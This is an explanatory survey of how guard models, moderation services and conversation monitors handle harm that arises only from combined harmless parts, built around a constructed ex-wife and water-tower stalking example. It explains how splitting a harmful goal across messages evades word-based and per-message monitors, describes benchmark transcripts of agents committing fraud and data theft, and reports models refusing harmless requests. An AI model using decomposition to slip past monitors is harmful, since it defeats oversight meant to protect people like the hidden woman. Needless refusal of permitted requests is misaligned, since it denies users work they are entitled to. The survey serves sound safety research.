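# Explaining why a request is harmful when no word in it is

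## How can a request be harmful when every word in it is harmless?

Companies that offer chatbots usually check what people ask of them, and guard models do much of this checking. A guard model is a separate classifier that reads requests, replies or whole conversations and gives a verdict of harmful or harmless. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reads each request before the assistant does and picks a label that combines the verdict with a policy category. After a harmful verdict, the service can refuse outright or do something milder. For example, Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with safeguards that hand queries on some topics to a less capable model.

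*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) formally divides a guard's decision into two steps. The guard first identifies the kind of danger a request involves and how severe it is, then applies a policy that defines what counts as harmful. Policies differ, so the same question about wine can be harmless on one service and harmful on another. Even when the policy is settled, the first step can be hard because the danger need not come from any individual word.

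Combined harm arises from parts of a text together when none of them is harmful alone. Social media moderators dealt with this problem well before chatbots. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) cites a post that orders a woman, by name, into the kitchen to make a sandwich. The post attacks her for being a woman but contains no slur or other telltale keyword, so the reader has to supply the stereotype. In the error analyses the paper surveyed, implicit wording like this was the most common explanation for hate speech that classifiers missed.

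### A worked example

The following request is constructed and concerns no real people. The letters are there for later reference.

> (A) "My ex-wife moved away and asked our friends not to tell me where."
> (B) "The photo she posted shows a blue water tower and a ferry."
> (C) "Which towns have both?"

Together, the three sentences describe a man trying to find a woman who has taken steps to stop him. A helpful answer could put her in danger, so the right verdict is "harmful". But no list of dangerous words would catch the request. Its most loaded term is probably "ex-wife", which also appears in many ordinary messages about custody, money and holiday plans.

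Without A, the request is a geography puzzle like the ones people set each other with holiday photos. Without B, "both" refers to nothing, so the assistant has no clue to work from. Without C, the man tells a story and asks for nothing. A and B together may make a careful reader uneasy, and a good assistant might answer them with some care, but it has no help to withhold.

Sentence B supplies the clues, and C asks for help. A doesn't change the answer, since the list of towns with a blue water tower and a ferry is the same whoever asks, but it makes the answer harmful. This is an interaction, which means that the parts together have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

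The same pattern occurs in software. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports tests of updates to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. The researchers took updates three at a time and counted a failure only if the full set broke a safety rule while every single update and every pair stayed acceptable. They found 15 such failures among 138 eligible triples on one benchmark and 3 among 578 on another. Updates are not sentences, so these rates don't show how often requests behave this way, but the same criterion applies exactly to requests. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, each unable to reach a forbidden capability alone, can reach it together, so checking the parts one by one doesn't guarantee that the whole is safe, and this is true of requests too.

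The example also has a harmless counterpart, meaning a text nearly identical to a harmful one that is itself harmless. Let A read "My ex-wife moved away and sent me a photo as a riddle, so that I could guess where", let B begin "The photo she sent", and leave C alone. The ex-wife, the move, the water tower and the ferry are all still there. Only her wishes have changed: now she wants him to work it out. (The guard has only his word for this, of course.)

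Researchers build such pairs to test whether a system can tell them apart, and some pairs are much easier than others. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) pairs a request for tips on evading taxes without getting caught with a question about reducing one's tax bill through legal planning. A crude filter could sort those two by the words "evading" and "legal", but it could not sort the water tower pair that way.

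### Where the combination can lie

The example is a case of composition, in which a guard that reads the whole message has, in principle, everything it needs to reach a verdict. Researchers can study composition by changing one part of a request at a time. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes an experiment of this sort on 147 harmful requests to AI agents. The researchers split each request into a topic, a requested operation and a detail that made it specific, then neutralised these parts in every combination. Neutralising the operation changed the rate at which agents let requests through by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The operation seems to matter more than the topic, although the paper warns that rewriting a part also changes its wording and sometimes makes it less natural. Each figure is also an average over cases where the other two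 parts were or were not neutralised, so it cannot show whether a part matters only in combination with the others, which is the question that combined harm raises.

The deciding fact may instead lie outside the text, in who is asking, about whom, and for what purpose. Suppose the man sends only B and C. On their face they are a puzzle. If his profile or an earlier conversation with the service shows that his former wife is hiding from him, the same two sentences become the harmful request again. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive guardrails, pairs single queries with both a benign and a malicious motive. Its guide for annotators has a separate label, "ambiguous", for requests that could reasonably be read either way, as B and C can on their own.

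*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much context affects people's judgements of problematic queries. It gave each query a safe context and an unsafe one, and a large group of annotators judged the queries in context. Context shifted their judgements substantially (p < 0.0001). The language models tested often disagreed with the annotators, especially commercial models in safe contexts. The contexts follow the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. It holds that information flows properly when the flow respects the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The theory fits the water tower example rather well. The ex-wife set a condition when she told her friends where she lives, and she posted a photo for people to look at. Neither act gave anyone permission to work out her town for her former husband.

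Context does not always change whether a request is judged harmful. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), which reuses these 450 queries, leaves out four of the 45 categories. In one of them, crimes involving children, the annotators judged every query unsafe whatever the context. In the other three, context barely changed their judgements.

Decomposition means splitting one harmful goal into several requests that each look harmless. In the three-message version of the example, the man writes A and receives some sympathy. A little later he describes the photo, as in B. Then he asks C. A guard that reads only the newest message receives only "Which towns have both?", which gives no grounds for concern. The split need not be deliberate, since people often tell a story in instalments.

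A guard that reads the entire conversation has all the pieces of a decomposed request, but it still has to put them together, and there is reason to doubt that it does so reliably. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) covers 15 models and 100 harmful objectives, placed in long texts either whole or in separate pieces. For general harm, 94.9 percent of responses were safe when the objective was stated in one place, compared with an average of 36.8 percent when the model had to assemble it. The gap appeared in all seven categories of harm. These models were assistants deciding whether to help, not guards, and the pieces were in one long text instead of a series of messages, so the result only suggests that guards may miss decomposed requests.

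### The opposite error

A system that reacts to words will also raise false alarms. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones in vocabulary, and 200 unsafe contrasts that differ from them by small edits. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, is contrasted with "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 percent. It did worst where a stated setting, such as a video game, made the words harmless, fully refusing 24 of those 25 questions. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words or phrases. Whole phrases can mislead a system too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) points out that the Python question contains "how to kill a python",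 and only the next word, "process", makes the harmless meaning clear.

Those scores are old, but models still refuse harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), small open models from Meta and Mistral complied with 49 to 81 percent of XSTest's safe questions, depending on which parts of a refusal the researchers' example answers contained. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and acknowledged at launch that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. An update described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cut the number of biology queries going to the weaker model by about 85 percent in Anthropic's testing.

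The false alarm over "kill" and the missed request about the water tower both happen because a system that scores words separately cannot detect when one part of a text changes what another part means. Making such a system more sensitive to words produces more false alarms without helping it catch a request that has no alarming words.

### What an explanation has to add

The standard guard model, as *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes it, reads the full conversation and generates either "safe" or "unsafe", without giving a reason. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) obtains the verdicts of two open guard models by comparing the scores for the two labels at a single position in the output. Piano, Battistin and colleagues (2026) object that such labels give users no evidence for the decision. Their collection of requests, *REMEDy*, marks harmful actions, the targets of those actions, and phrases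 that are misleading but harmless. Some newer guards provide more than a label; for example, *TRACE* (2026) lists one from OpenAI that also explains its judgements.

Explanations come in four main formats. A span explanation marks or scores the spans (continuous stretches of text, from one word to several sentences) that supposedly caused the verdict. Each score is called an attribution and represents that span's share in the verdict. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one of several ways to compute attributions. A counterfactual edit is a small change to the input that reverses the verdict, such as swapping the friends' silence for the riddle. A written reason, or natural-language rationale, explains the verdict in ordinary sentences. An intent graph records actors, targets, aims and requested help, with labelled links between them.

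In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing two qualities of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the verdict, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, faithful or not. People can judge only plausibility, because anyone who could see how the model reached its decision wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

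Real systems can easily have such a gap. The guard in *SentGuard* (2026), which checks a chatbot's replies, gives its verdict before the supporting evidence so that the service can act without waiting. The evidence therefore cannot have helped to produce the verdict. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, describes a probe that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network, on every request. Because the probe works from these numbers rather than from words, any explanation of its flags in words is a translation.

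It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats faithfulness as a form of accuracy, which can be assessed only if the explanation makes a definite claim. "This request raised safety concerns" is too vague to check, but "Without sentence A the verdict would have been harmless" can be tested by removing A and running the guard again. Even so, researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

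A correct verdict and a good explanation are therefore separate things. Suppose a guard flags the request about the ex-wife only because "ex-wife" appeared in many threatening messages during its training. The verdict is correct, but it doesn't depend on what makes the request harmful, and the guard will probably flag the riddle as well. If the guard then adds a written reason about a man tracking down someone who is avoiding him, readers will agree with the reason and wrongly assume that it led to the verdict. Conversely, a guard that flags the Python question and highlights "kill" has reached the wrong verdict but may have explained it faithfully.

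Experiments on image classifiers in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) support this. Training that made explanations more plausible, or made the model rely less on misleading shortcuts, did not reliably make the explanations more faithful. One method made them less faithful even as it made the model more resistant to shortcuts. Human review does not solve this problem either. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two annotators checked whether the labels on 128 items were correct and whether the explanations were consistent with them. One annotator passed every item and the other passed all but one. Consistency is useful, but the invented reason about the ex-wife would also pass that check.

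How much an explanation's faithfulness and plausibility matter depends on who is reading it. A user whose harmless question the service has blocked wants to know what to change or how to object. The adverse action notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down are a reasonable example to follow, but a user with bad intentions would read the same notice. A human moderator with a queue to clear needs to see quickly which facts combine to make a request harmful. In 2021, Yin and Zubiaga left open how moderators could best use a model's output and whether it would make their decisions more or less biased.

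An auditor checks from outside whether the verdicts have proper grounds, so a convincing but unfaithful explanation is worse for them than none. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. The developer has the greatest need for a faithful explanation, even if it looks odd. If the guard did react to "ex-wife", a highlight on that one word helps the developer fix the guard, though a moderator would find it useless.

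## How well do moderation systems recognise harm that arises from a combination?

The request about the ex-wife is a single constructed case. Since 2020, researchers have assembled thousands of posts, memes and image sets that combine harmless-looking parts into something harmful, and have tested moderation systems on them. Most systems miss a large share of these items, but the share depends heavily on the system, and some of the misses have causes other than the combination.

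### Implied hatred in posts

Most early hate speech datasets contained few examples of combined harm, because researchers found their material by searching for slurs and similar terms. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) instead collected posts made between 2015 and 2017 by the most-followed Twitter accounts of American hate groups, then filtered out the openly abusive ones. Three crowd workers labelled each post in a sample of the rest. By majority vote, 4,909 posts were implicit hate and only 933 were explicit.

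The researchers then sorted the implicit posts into six classes: white grievance, which casts the majority as the real victim of racism; incitement to violence, which includes praise of hate groups and their ideologies; inferiority language; irony; stereotypes and misinformation; and threats and intimidation. Crowd workers found these distinctions too subtle and agreed less than 30 percent of the time, so three trained research assistants labelled the posts instead. They reached only moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 in one check and 0.55 in a later one (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After the assistants had labelled extra examples of the rarer classes, the collection held 6,346 implicitly hateful posts, each with written statements of its target and implied meaning.

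The best classifier, built on the language model BERT, reached an F1 score of 70.4. F1 combines the share of hateful posts a system catches with the share of posts it flags that are hateful. Google's Perspective, a commercial service trained on explicit hate, reached 55.2.

Commercial services still had this weakness in 2025. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five of them with five million queries and found that all five let through too much implicit hate. Word-by-word scoring also leads to false alarms. The same services relied on names for groups, such as "black", and wrongly flagged both slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed and replies that argue against hate speech.

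Many implicit posts state only one part of an argument and leave the reader to supply the other. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested systems on 4,745 generated posts that state more of the argument. One statement gives a widely shared belief, for instance that groups which increase crime harm the community. Another claims that a particular group increases crime in the town. The reader concludes that the group harms the community, that people should control harmful things, and that the group should go. Hate speech classifiers, general-purpose language models and guard models all did worse on these posts than on open statements of the same hostile view. Because the view stays the same, a change of subject can't explain the drop. But the claim about crime is hardly innocent by itself, so this is a weaker form of combined harm than the water tower request.

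### Captions that need their pictures

Memes let researchers separate the parts more cleanly. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today" on a picture of a skunk. The caption and the picture are each harmless, but together they are an insult. The Facebook researchers built a dataset of 10,000 memes in which the harm was hatred of a protected group. They discarded memes with slurs, because a slur makes the harm recognisable without the picture.

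For each hateful meme, annotators then looked for the smallest replacement of picture or caption that would make it harmless. In the illustration, roses could replace the skunk, or the caption could become "skunks have a very particular smell". A system that uses only captions must classify the skunk and rose memes with the same caption the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. A system that uses only pictures likewise gets one of the two skunk memes wrong.

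The test set was half hateful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50 percent. The image-only models scored about 52 percent and the text-only model scored 62.8 percent. The best model that used both image and text scored 69.5 percent, well below the 84.7 percent that trained human annotators scored.

The counterparts have a weakness, though. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) points out that most of the harmless captions simply describe the picture, so a system could learn to recognise descriptions. Only a fifth of the memes in the test set have a replaced picture, and those are the ones where the caption misleads. A system that judged every caption perfectly, including the replacements, could therefore reach about 80 percent without looking at a picture. The text-only model scored far lower, so it made little use of this shortcut. Still, a high score on this dataset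 wouldn't prove that a system had read picture and caption together.

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, mapped the combinations more fully. Annotators rated each picture, its text and the pair together as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject to inform or discuss. Three ratings with three levels allow 27 patterns, and 17 of them occurred among the dataset's 8,187 pairs. One unsafe pair combines a picture of a rooftop with the words "I've always wondered what falling feels like", each of which is safe on its own.

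The water tower request fits this scheme if the man uploads the photo itself and writes sentence A followed by "Which town is this?" The picture is safe on its own but unsafe when combined with the text. Annotators might rate the text alone as safe, or as borderline because it shows that she doesn't want him to know.

The researchers tested seventeen models, all from 2025 or earlier. When the picture, text and pair were all unsafe, models chose the right rating about 90 percent of the time. When two safe parts made an unsafe pair, they were right only 20 to 55 percent of the time, and random guessing among the three ratings would give 33 percent. The agreement statistics list 126 pairs of annotator ratings for this second pattern, which implies about 42 items, since three annotators give three pairs per item. With that few items, chance could move a model's score by 12 to 15 points in either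 direction, which is not enough to explain the gap between the two patterns.

In 34 percent of the errors on pairs, the model rated the picture and the text correctly on their own but misjudged the combination. In the other errors, it also misjudged at least one of the parts. The 34 percent covers all the patterns, so it includes false alarms as well as missed harm. False alarms were common because models tended to flag any pair with an unsafe part, even when the text asked an educational question about an unsafe picture.

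The researchers also told models to assess the picture, then the text, then the two together. This raised the F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 45.8 to 54.4 but made almost no difference to the better models. The best result with these instructions was 64.3, against 91 for human annotators.

### Harmless images and harmless concepts

Newer models do considerably better on a related task. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, collected 1,434 sets of images that are harmful only as a set. One shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest an overdose. The researchers added an equal number of harmless sets and kept 574 sets for testing, half of them harmful. Some of the results were:

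| System | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (guard model) | 5.6% | 99.3% |
| Alibaba (moderation service) | 10.5% | 95.1% |
| OpenAI (moderation service) | 16.4% | 96.5% |
| Baidu (moderation service) | 22.0% | 96.5% |
| Tencent (moderation service) | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% |
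| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 45.0% | 96.2% |
| MiShield-8B, the same model after training | 92.0% | 90.2% |

The table is a little unfair to the moderation services. They accept only one image at a time, so the researchers pasted each set into a single picture. GPT-5.4 caught only 58.5 percent when given pasted pictures, which shows that the format alone lowers detection somewhat. The table may also overstate how well GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude perform, because all three helped to label the dataset.

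Claude Opus 4.6 caught nearly all the harmful sets but also flagged about a third of the harmless ones. GPT-5.4 flagged far fewer harmless sets, but it mistook a hobbyists' exchange, shown through collectibles, cash changing hands and handwritten records, for an illegal deal. A system that has learned to connect clues can evidently connect too many, and a guard that does this might well flag the ex-wife's riddle.

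Image generators raise a different problem, since there the system itself produces the combined harm. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TwoHamsters*, wrote the condition for it as a formula:

F(v₁) ∧ F(v₂) ∧ ¬F(v₁ ⊕ v₂)

F(x) is true if x complies with the safety policy, and ⊕ puts two concepts in the same picture. Each concept is therefore acceptable alone, but a picture of both is not. The name comes from hamsters, which are solitary and fight to the death if housed together. The dataset has 17,500 prompts built on 51 pairs of concepts, such as a mosque and a pig, or a person bathing and a camera.

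Of ten image generators, the older ones produced fewer harmful combinations. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced them for 59 percent of the prompts, and the newer FLUX.1 for 99.5 percent. An image counts as a failure only if both concepts are recognisable in it, and older models are worse at drawing what a prompt asks for, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 may have failed less often for that reason rather than because it was safer by design.

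The filters mostly failed to catch such images. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker caught none of them, and LLaVA-Guard, a guard model for images, caught 41 percent. A filter that reads the prompt caught 81.5 percent, but the comparison gives no false alarm rate, so it may flag many harmless prompts too. One likely reason for the misses is that many filters are built on CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. CLIP places the harmful images between the groups of images that show only one of the two concepts, and it matches them more closely to a plain description of their contents than to the names of harms.

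Zhang and colleagues then trained a detector on part of the dataset, and it caught 99.5 percent of the harmful images in the rest. Since its design differed little from that of an existing filter, they concluded that the filters lacked suitable training examples, not capacity. But the detector's training data included the dataset's concept pairs, so it may have learned which pairs are harmful without learning to judge new ones. Its scores correlated with human ratings of risk at 0.83 on this dataset but only 0.49 on a different collection of harmful combinations.

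### Do safety benchmarks measure this at all?

Many safety benchmarks test something easier than recognising harm that arises from a combination. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that widely used datasets of harmful requests rely too heavily on words with overtly negative or sensitive connotations. Some new benchmarks are deliberately designed around harm in a single phrase. *UniSAFE* (2026), which covers models that handle both text and images, builds its items around an "unsafe trigger", the smallest phrase that makes a request break the rules. This makes it clear what each item tests, but it excludes requests like the one about the water tower, which have no such phrase.

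A model can do well on such benchmarks and still depend on particular words. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a word such as "explicit" or "naughty" into requests for films and other media from users whom the context presented as children. Most models changed their behaviour substantially, largely by refusing more often. The researchers regard the intent as unchanged, which is debatable, since asking for an "explicit movie" is arguably a different request. They also swapped internal activations between versions of a request and found that the word had its effect in the early layers of the network, which fits a reaction to the word itself better than a judgement about the whole request.

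Tests for false alarms don't fill the gap either. Arbiter, the guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flagged only 4.8 percent of the safe questions in XSTest, the collection that includes the question about the Python process. This is real progress on false alarms, but a guard can pass by learning that "kill" is harmless before "process" and harmful before "person", without ever having to find harm where no phrase is alarming.

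Palaskar and colleagues compared seven earlier benchmarks that pair images with text and found that only three include unsafe pairs made of two safe parts. Two of these consist entirely of such pairs, but they are small, with 167 and 400 items. The larger of the two, MSTS, does not measure whether a system recognises combined harm, because every item is harmful and a system that flags everything gets full marks. The open model GLM-4.1V scored 99.5 percent on MSTS but 40.8 percent on VLSU, where about a third of the pairs are unsafe and flagging every pair would score 33 percent. Its MSTS score therefore probably reflects a tendency to flag more than an understanding of images and text together.

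### Missing knowledge and disputed labels

Perhaps these systems combine parts well enough but lack the knowledge that connects them. Someone who doesn't know that Islam forbids pork will see nothing wrong with a pig beside a mosque. VLSU's 34 percent figure can't show whether this is the problem, because a model would rate both parts correctly and get the pair wrong whether it lacked the connecting fact or couldn't combine the parts.

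ElSherief and colleagues read 100 hateful posts that their best classifier had missed. Fifteen percent used coded symbols that the classifier didn't know, such as abbreviations of white supremacist slogans. Another 19 percent depended on how statements relate, as in "I like him and he's white", which is insulting because it suggests that one fact explains the other. Adding information from two large knowledge collections, Wikidata and ConceptNet, didn't improve the classifier. The researchers took this as a hint that the difficulty lies in reasoning about how the people and groups in a post relate. This is weak evidence, since only about half the posts matched anything in Wikidata and the method averaged the matching entries.

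MiShield's training is better evidence that models don't miss these harms simply because they lack knowledge. Training on fewer than 2,300 image sets doubled the share of harmful sets that the model caught, though it scored 6 points lower on harmless ones. So few examples can hardly have taught it what pills or trains are. More likely it already knew and had not learned to use that knowledge for this task. The training also helped with kinds of risk that the researchers had left out of it, where MiShield had the best overall accuracy, so the model had learned more than a list of bad sets. Su and colleagues report a similar result for text, where systems detected the hostile posts much better when they also received the intermediate steps of the argument. But those steps state the hostility more openly, so part of the improvement may come from the added words.

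Recognising the harm in the water tower request takes no special knowledge. Any current language model can infer that a woman who asks her friends to keep her address from someone doesn't want him to find it. If a guard model could infer this when asked directly but still passed the request, lack of knowledge would be a poor explanation for the error.

Moderation systems sometimes miss harm that can be recognised without background knowledge or combining separate elements. In its error analysis, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes generated images with overt hateful content, and others that plainly show self-injury, which moderation systems failed to flag. A missed combination is therefore weak evidence that the combination caused the miss, unless the same system reliably catches overt harm of the same kind. VLSU and *SoftHateBench* both make that comparison.

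Disputed labels are a more serious problem for the hate speech results. The crowd workers for *Latent Hatred* were unanimous on only 45.6 percent of posts, so some of the classifier's apparent errors are cases where reasonable people disagree. People scored 84.7 percent on Hateful Memes, which suggests that disagreement accounts for about half of the best model's shortfall from a perfect score, but the model still scored 15 points below people.

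In VLSU, annotators agreed 82.5 percent of the time on unsafe pairs made of two safe parts, slightly more than the 78.9 percent for unsafe pairs whose parts were also unsafe. Disputed labels therefore can't explain why models did so much worse on the combinations. However, the annotators were employees applying one company's policy, and the dataset left out some items they could not agree on. Agreement was lowest, at 54.1 percent, when two borderline parts made an unsafe pair, so a model's answer that differs from the official label may be defensible in those cases.

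## What happens when the harm is spread over several messages?

A moderation system receives all of a post, meme or set of images at once, so even if it misses the harm, it has every part available. In a conversation, the parts arrive one at a time, as in the three-message version of the water tower request, and the service has to decide after each message whether to continue.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define decomposition formally. Let h be a harmful goal and q₁ to qₖ the requests a user sends. The requests are a decomposition of h when

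(q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ) ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k

The sign ⊨ means the requests on the left are enough to accomplish the goal on the right, and ⊭ means they are not. In the example, k is 3 and the goal h is to find a woman who is hiding from the man asking. The definition requires only that no single request be enough, so two requests out of seven could be enough. The example meets a stricter test, because no two of its messages are enough either.

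The definition still applies when unrelated requests are mixed in. If the man asked for a dinner recipe between B and C, the whole set would still achieve the goal. The formula also doesn't include whether the user split the goal on purpose, so it covers unplanned splits too, although the paper treats decomposition as an attack.

### What the monitor reads

A monitor is a system that follows a conversation as it develops and can interrupt it. It can be a guard model or a general language model instructed to score how suspicious the conversation looks. Pramod and colleagues describe each monitor by what it sees, at which messages it gives a score, and what it judges. These choices can change the verdict on the same conversation.

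Suppose the conversation has six messages: the man sends A, B and C, and the replies are a sympathetic message, a remark about the photo, and a list of ferry towns. A monitor that sees only the newest message passes all six, since even the last question and the list of ferry towns look harmless on their own. A monitor that reads the whole conversation and judges the man's intent should classify it as harmful at C. It might do so at B, when he starts to describe her photo, though he hasn't asked for anything yet.

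A third kind of monitor reads the whole conversation but judges only what the assistant does. It has nothing to flag until the assistant lists the towns. If the assistant declines to answer C, this monitor never flags the conversation as harmful, even though the man has made the same request.

### Questions that refer back

A word such as "both" or "she" often links the messages by referring to something earlier. For *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) built 1,400 conversations around such links. They took 100 harmful prompts from each of 14 categories and used GPT-4 to expand each into a three-turn conversation. The last turn asks the harmful question but refers back to its subject instead of naming it.

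Five small open models answered both the original prompts and the conversations. A classifier labelled the replies. On a sample, it agreed with human annotators more than 85 percent of the time.

| Model | Harmful replies to single prompts | Harmful replies to conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 34.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| ChatGLM3 | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 15.3% |
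| Llama 3 | 34.9% | 11.0% |

Three models did worse in conversation, Mistral barely changed, and Llama 3 did much better. Yu and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from Llama 3 refusing more often, some categories of harm becoming easier to recognise, and the longer conversations giving the models more context. Sentence A provides such context, so a model that takes it into account has more reason to refuse C than a model that receives the puzzle alone.

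The researchers also told two of the models to work out what each reference stood for and rewrite the question in full before replying. The share of harmful replies fell from 13.5 to 9.7 percent for ChatGLM3 and from 15.3 to 12.9 percent for Mistral. A plain instruction to answer safely worked slightly better, and both methods made the replies less helpful.

Rewriting C to stand alone would not reveal the harm in the water tower case. It would become "Which towns have both a blue water tower and a ferry?", which is complete but still looks harmless, because nothing in C refers to the ex-wife's wishes. *CoSafe* therefore tests a narrower skill than this case requires. Some of its final questions also sound hostile even before the reader works out what they refer to. The paper's illustration, for example, asks for insults about a person with a condition named in an earlier turn. Every conversation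 also ends in a harmful question, so the collection cannot be used to measure how many harmless conversations a system would wrongly stop.

### Longer sequences

Chen and colleagues (2025) built DecomposedHarm, a dataset that includes both harmful and harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues, who reuse it, describe it as a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, rewritten as sequences of innocent-looking requests and checked by people. They use 582 harmful sequences and 583 ordinary tasks with the same structure. The harmful sequences contain three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. Each is marked at the request that makes the goal achievable, which is the last request in 479 of them.

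Chen and colleagues tested what they call a sequential monitor on these sequences. After each input, it reads all the inputs so far and estimates the probability that the user is trying to do something harmful. In one version, the monitor lists up to five hypotheses about the user's goal, gives each a probability of harm, and reports the highest. The approach worked well even with cheap models, though unrelated requests in between made the harm harder to recognise.

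The scoring gives credit for any flag at or before the marked request. A monitor that flags a harmful conversation at its first message, for no good reason, therefore scores as well as one that waits until the requests together reveal the harm. This matters little if the monitor only has to decide whether to block the conversation, but a great deal if it also has to point to the reason.

### When does a conversation become harmful?

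Pramod and colleagues tried to measure timing directly. They turned the DecomposedHarm sequences into full transcripts by having Google's model Gemma 4 write the agent's side and simulate the output of every tool. They added a harder version of the 582 harmful conversations, with unrelated requests mixed in, and 1,644 conversations in which the assistant refuses partway. Another 2,828 transcripts concern prompt injection, where a malicious instruction reaches an agent inside material such as an email. They tested 17 monitor configurations on the full set of about 6,200 transcripts. Fourteen were sets of instructions for general language models, and three were set-ups of guard models.

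Each harmful conversation has a harm window, which opens when the assistant first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. One transcript has 72 messages and ends in the theft of a company's financial data. The agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends out the stolen data at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A first flag at message 14 is too early because a draft has harmed nobody yet, and a first flag at message 71 is too late.

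The results below use Gemma 4 as the monitor. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other columns give shares of the harmful conversations, with the monitor set to flag at most about a tenth of the harmless ones. The third column uses the threshold with the best timing on the test data, and the last uses a threshold chosen beforehand on other conversations, as a real service would have to do.

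| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Flagged anywhere | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Whole conversation, for the intent of all the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| Whole conversation, for the assistant's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Quotes that a first step picks from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

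A monitor can have a high AUC and poor timing because the AUC doesn't depend on when the high score occurs. Each conversation gets the highest score that any of its messages received, so one that scores 9 out of 10 at its second message counts the same as one that scores 9 at the moment of the theft. With the preset threshold, the monitor that judges overall intent was nearly always right that something was wrong, but it raised its first flag before the window in 89 percent of harmful conversations and after it in 1 percent.

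The typical window covers about ten messages, and the harmful conversations average 30 messages, or 42 counting the unrelated requests. A flag placed at random would therefore land inside the window perhaps a quarter to a third of the time. With preset thresholds, only the monitor that works from quotes does clearly better than chance, and the margin is small.

### How bad are the early flags?

Some of the early flags are better than the scoring suggests. The window can open only at a message from the assistant, so a monitor that flags the user's request just before it gets no credit. When the researchers counted only the scores on assistant messages, the intent monitor rose from 17 to 41 percent at its best threshold. In the water tower conversation, the window would contain only the list of towns, and a flag on C would count as early. Waiting for the assistant to commit itself makes some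 sense for an agent that takes many steps, but a chatbot service would want to intervene at C.

Other early flags fell on preparation. Of 21 that the researchers examined, 18 were on steps such as drafting a fraudulent message or looking up a private person, which the labelling rules deliberately exclude. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one was a clear mistake. The labels came from a language model, Claude Opus 5. A second model chose the same message in 27 of 40 conversations, so some of a monitor's apparent misses may reflect uncertainty in the labels.

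The AUC figures probably overstate how well the monitors detect combined harm. A monitor that reads one assistant message at a time still flags 78 percent of the harmful conversations, which should be impossible if every part were harmless. In 636 of the 1,059 conversations with a labelled window, the agent did something harmful, such as logging in with stolen passwords, before it turned to the final goal. The formal definition allows such conversations because it requires only that no single request achieve the *final* goal, but they are not strictly cases of combined harm.

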